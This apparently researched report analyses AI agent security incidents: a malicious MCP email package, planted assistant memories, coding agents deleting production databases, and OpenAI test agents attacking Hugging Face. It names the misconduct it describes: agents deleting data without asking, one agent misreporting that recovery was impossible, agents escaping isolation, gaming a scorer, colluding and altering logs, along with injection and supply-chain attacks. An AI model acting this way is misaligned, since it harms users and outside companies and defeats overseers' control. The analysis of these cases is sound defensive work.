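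Expert Insights' *AI-Assistant MCP Downloaded 1,500 Times Per Week Found Stealing Emails* reports Koi's estimate that the package may have exposed between 3,000 and 15,000 emails. The estimate is based on download counts, which don't show how many people used the package, and the true number is unknown. The package was removed from npm after Koi contacted the developer, but copies already installed remained dangerous.

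The usual check on a tool call would not have caught this. Suppose the furniture shop's agent used the package to email a customer her delivery date. The agent's request would name only the customer and look correct in the agent's log, because the server would add the other recipient afterwards. To catch it, the shop would have had to inspect the new version before installing it, or compare the recipients the agent requested with those the email service received.

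An allow list that named the approved version would have blocked the update until somebody approved it. But the package may not have been on any list. In ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails*, Koi's co-founder Idan Dardikman says MCP servers do not appear in companies' inventories, skip supplier reviews and bypass email gateways. Koi sells software that keeps such inventories, but a company can test his claim by listing what its own agents have installed.

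A larger case followed in March 2026. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) reports that a compromised version of LiteLLM, a package that connects many agent frameworks to language models, was available for three hours and downloaded nearly 47,000 times. A rule to wait a day before installing updates would have prevented those installations, but it would help much less against malicious code that nobody notices for weeks.

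### Memory: recommendations that companies planted

The marketing attempts that Microsoft (2026) reported in February mostly used "Summarize with AI" buttons on companies' web pages. Clicking a button opened the reader's own assistant with a prewritten prompt, which contained a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. The companies came from more than a dozen industries, including finance and health, and one was a security company.

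Microsoft did not measure the harm. Its story of a finance chief who signs a large contract because of a planted recommendation is hypothetical. It also used an invented website to illustrate how an assistant could save the site as a trusted source. The illustration is evidence that an assistant can store such a request, but not that anyone received worse advice or lost money. Microsoft adds that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that some reported behaviours no longer worked.

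The missing check was to ask the user before the assistant saved anything. Recording the source might not have been enough, because the request arrived as if the user had typed it. The software could have labelled it "from the user", the most trusted label. To label it correctly, the software would have had to distinguish text a person types from text a link supplies.

Microsoft lists several protections in its products, including filters and a page where users can see what the assistant has saved. It also advises users to check links before clicking and to delete suspicious memories. The advice is reasonable, but a user who does not know about the planted entry has little reason to look for it.

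### Planning: a database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS makes reservation and payment software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* how a coding agent deleted the company's live database in April 2026. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment (a separate copy of the system for testing) when it came across mismatched credentials. According to Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), the agent tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume instead of stopping to ask. One request to the hosting company, Railway, deleted the database and the backups stored with it.

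The disruption lasted about 30 hours and also affected the rental firms, some of which could not operate without the software. Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware (2026).

The agent made a bad plan, but several ordinary checks could have stopped it. gu-log's *9 Seconds to Wipe Production* (2026) quotes Crane as saying that the agent's token was created for changing internet domains but could also delete live data. A narrower token would have blocked the deletion, and backups in a separate account would have survived it. Railway also had no way to undo a deletion made through its programming interface, and has since introduced a 48-hour delay for these requests.

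Reviewing the plan beforehand might not have helped, because few people would carefully review a routine task in a test environment. Afterwards, the agent wrote a "confession" that the press quoted widely. It is weak evidence of why the agent deleted the volume, for the same reason that a chain of thought is.

A similar deletion had occurred nine months earlier. Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with an agent from the coding company Replit. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025) reports his account that the agent deleted a database even though he had told it not to change any code without permission. The agent then told him that restoring the data would not work, but he recovered it himself. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit's chief executive called the deletion "unacceptable"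 and announced automatic separation of development and live databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can only plan.

Lemkin had relied on instructions in the prompt to control the agent, and Replit responded mainly with limits in software. These changes protected only Replit's customers. The same kind of separation failed at PocketOS, which used a different agent and host.

### Where the labels disagree

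The table shows how each classification applies to these four incidents. Koi reports that OWASP's incident tracker lists postmark-mcp under ASI04. The other labels are based on the definitions in each text, and another reader could reasonably choose different ones.

| Incident | IMDA: where the fault arose | IMDA: harm | Joint guidance of the six agencies | OWASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift | No matching place | Data breach | Privilege | ASI03; also ASI04 for Salesloft's customers |
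| postmark-mcp | Protocols | Data breach | Structural, or design and configuration | ASI04 |
| Planted recommendations | No place for memory; tools if treated as an injection | Biased or unfair actions, if the advice changed | Behaviour | ASI06 |
| PocketOS | Planning | Unauthorised action and disruption | Behaviour, privilege, or design and configuration | ASI02, ASI03 or ASI10 |

The classifications agree most closely on postmark-mcp. All three can describe an outside component that turned malicious, and their advice leads to similar checks on what a company installs.

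IMDA's list of faults doesn't cover the Drift theft because no part of the agent malfunctioned. Its framework includes rules on identity under controls, so a team that works only from the list could miss stolen tokens. GovTech's ARC framework would cover this case and Microsoft's better because it includes risks for both access rights and memory.

The labels for PocketOS matter more, because they lead to different remedies. A team that files the deletion under planning might review the agent's plans, while a team that files it under privilege would replace the token. ASI10, rogue agents, also seems to fit, and the security company Aikido gives the example of a cost-cutting agent that deletes backups. The remedies Aikido lists include monitoring and kill switches, but nobody could have noticed this deletion and stopped the agent within nine seconds. The privilege label would have been the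 most useful, even though the event began with a bad decision by the agent.

Microsoft avoids such a choice by labelling each stage of the attack separately, using two public catalogues of attack methods from MITRE, a US non-profit organisation. The click on the link, the injected request and the saved memory each have a different label. The same method would work for PocketOS, with separate labels for the agent's plan, its token and the missing delay. Each label would then mark a place where a check could have prevented or limited the harm.

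### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The main sources on the fifth incident are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which describes an outside investigation. Two of the three investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment for the assessment. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text, but the investigators say nothing important to their conclusions is missing except where they note it.

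In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, and ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions through an internal service for downloading software. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

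Many of these agents had tasks that may have been impossible. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents looked for ways to get a passing score anyway, and Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the agents' attempts to find solutions online, though it also describes their interest in the scorer. Many agents already had the correct answer but continued because they wrongly assumed that the scorer would also check how they had found it.

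The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Some agents copied private test data into a public dataset. They also broke into an application belonging to a customer of another cloud company, Modal, and into part of OpenAI's own research systems. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Knowing this may help people understand the models, but Hugging Face still had to deal with a real intrusion.

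OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. One of its teams noticed message-board activity and unauthorised internet access in late May. On 5 July, a security team began repairing the download service after an outage, but the leaders of that response did not know how important the agents' messages were. OpenAI then restarted the tests. On 20 July, it linked its agents to the intrusion, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it.

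### Testing, groups of agents and outsiders

The classifications cover parts of this incident. In OWASP's list, it could fall under ASI10, because the agents departed from their task, or ASI03, because they used other people's credentials. The six agencies would probably call the pursuit of a score a behaviour risk and the spread between systems a structural one. The harms IMDA names include unauthorised actions and data breaches, both of which occurred.

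They fit a developer's own testing less well. IMDA's framework, which is for deployers, treats an isolated test environment as the place where an agent's action-space is smallest, but that is true only while the isolation works. OpenAI's agents were permitted to reach very little but could reach whatever they managed to break into, and a test of hacking ability selects for that skill. A developer running such a test would have to assess what the agent could reach as well as what it is permitted to do.

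The joint guidance is broader because it starts with design and development. Its advice on isolation and narrow permissions applies to a laboratory as much as to a bank. But its advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks does little to help a developer who is testing how dangerous a model is. That developer needs rules on when a test may start, who watches it and when it must stop.

All three classifications discuss groups of agents, but they mostly assume that somebody connected the agents on purpose. A company cannot apply IMDA's controls on messages and shared memory to a channel it does not know about, for example. OWASP's ASI07 concerns forged or altered messages, but the messages on this board were mostly genuine. IMDA's description of collusion fits better, since nobody told the agents to cooperate.

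The agencies' warning about trust between agents also applies here. One agent had reasoned that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. When another agent posted "GO" on the board, the first agent treated the message as permission and continued, although the second had no authority to grant it. Software that accepted authorisation only from OpenAI's staff could have made it explicit that agents could not authorise each other, but it would also have needed to control the connection the agents were using.

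Other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to prevent the transfer of private data. But Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase of the attack quickly joined in. A company therefore could not have relied on the agents to restrain each other.

The largest gap in the classifications is harm to outsiders. IMDA's list includes disruption to connected systems, but OpenAI had not connected its agents to Hugging Face, so a risk assessment that started from the agents' intended connections would have left Hugging Face out. The classifications also give more detail on how an organisation should control its own agents than on what it should do for a company those agents attack, such as giving prompt notice or helping with repairs. Hugging Face could not approve the test, inspect the logs or switch off the agents. Its main protection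 was its own security, and the agents found flaws in it that the company did not know about. The car rental firms in the PocketOS case were also outsiders, but unlike Hugging Face they had a supplier to complain to.

### Which faults had a known remedy

Known controls would have prevented or greatly reduced the harm in the first four incidents. These include restricted tokens, reviewed package versions, confirmation of saved memories, and a delay on deletions. None of them depends on a better model. However, a company that holds back updates for review also leaves older faults in place for longer.

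Part of the Hugging Face intrusion also had known remedies. OpenAI already had software that monitors models' chains of thought, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. In later tests with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) also concludes that the safeguards in the company's products would have identified the activity as unsafe.

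These results are plausible, but OpenAI produced them itself, after the event. It had also improved its monitoring for the investigation, using what it had learned about this behaviour. Wijk and colleagues did not check OpenAI's claims. They found that agents had altered part of the record in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, which suggests another limit. The alterations were small, but they support the six agencies' advice to keep agents from writing to logs.

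Better escalation would also have helped. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive an alert of the highest severity are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This resembles IMDA's advice to refuse an action when no approver is available. A similar rule in May might have prevented the July attack, but only if the team that noticed the first signs had known whom to tell.

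Other faults did not belong to any one control point. The agents combined several previously unknown flaws, so nobody could have written a rule naming them in advance. They used a service they legitimately needed to install software, and many of their requests would have looked ordinary one at a time. They also passed discoveries to each other, so closing one route did not remove what the group had learned. Separate limits on the network, credentials and logs can contain such a group better than any one of them alone, because the agents have to defeat several. OpenAI designed its new isolation measures this way, so that one compromised workload should not be enough to reach the internet.

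Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company similarly concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, meaning that the models did not pursue the goals their developer intended. OpenAI is therefore also training its models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. This training could make attacks less frequent, but it cannot guarantee a limit.

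Official responses included the Australian Signals Directorate's July advice and the NCSC's interim guidance in August. Both are voluntary and mainly concern organisations that use agents. In *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), IANS reports that its experts still see open questions about which standards and governance the industry should adopt.

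METR wants independent investigators to look for the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder, the investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Wijk and colleagues had more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, but their investigation did not cover the earlier incidents during training. They could therefore describe how the agents behaved in July much better than they could explain how the agents came to behave that way.
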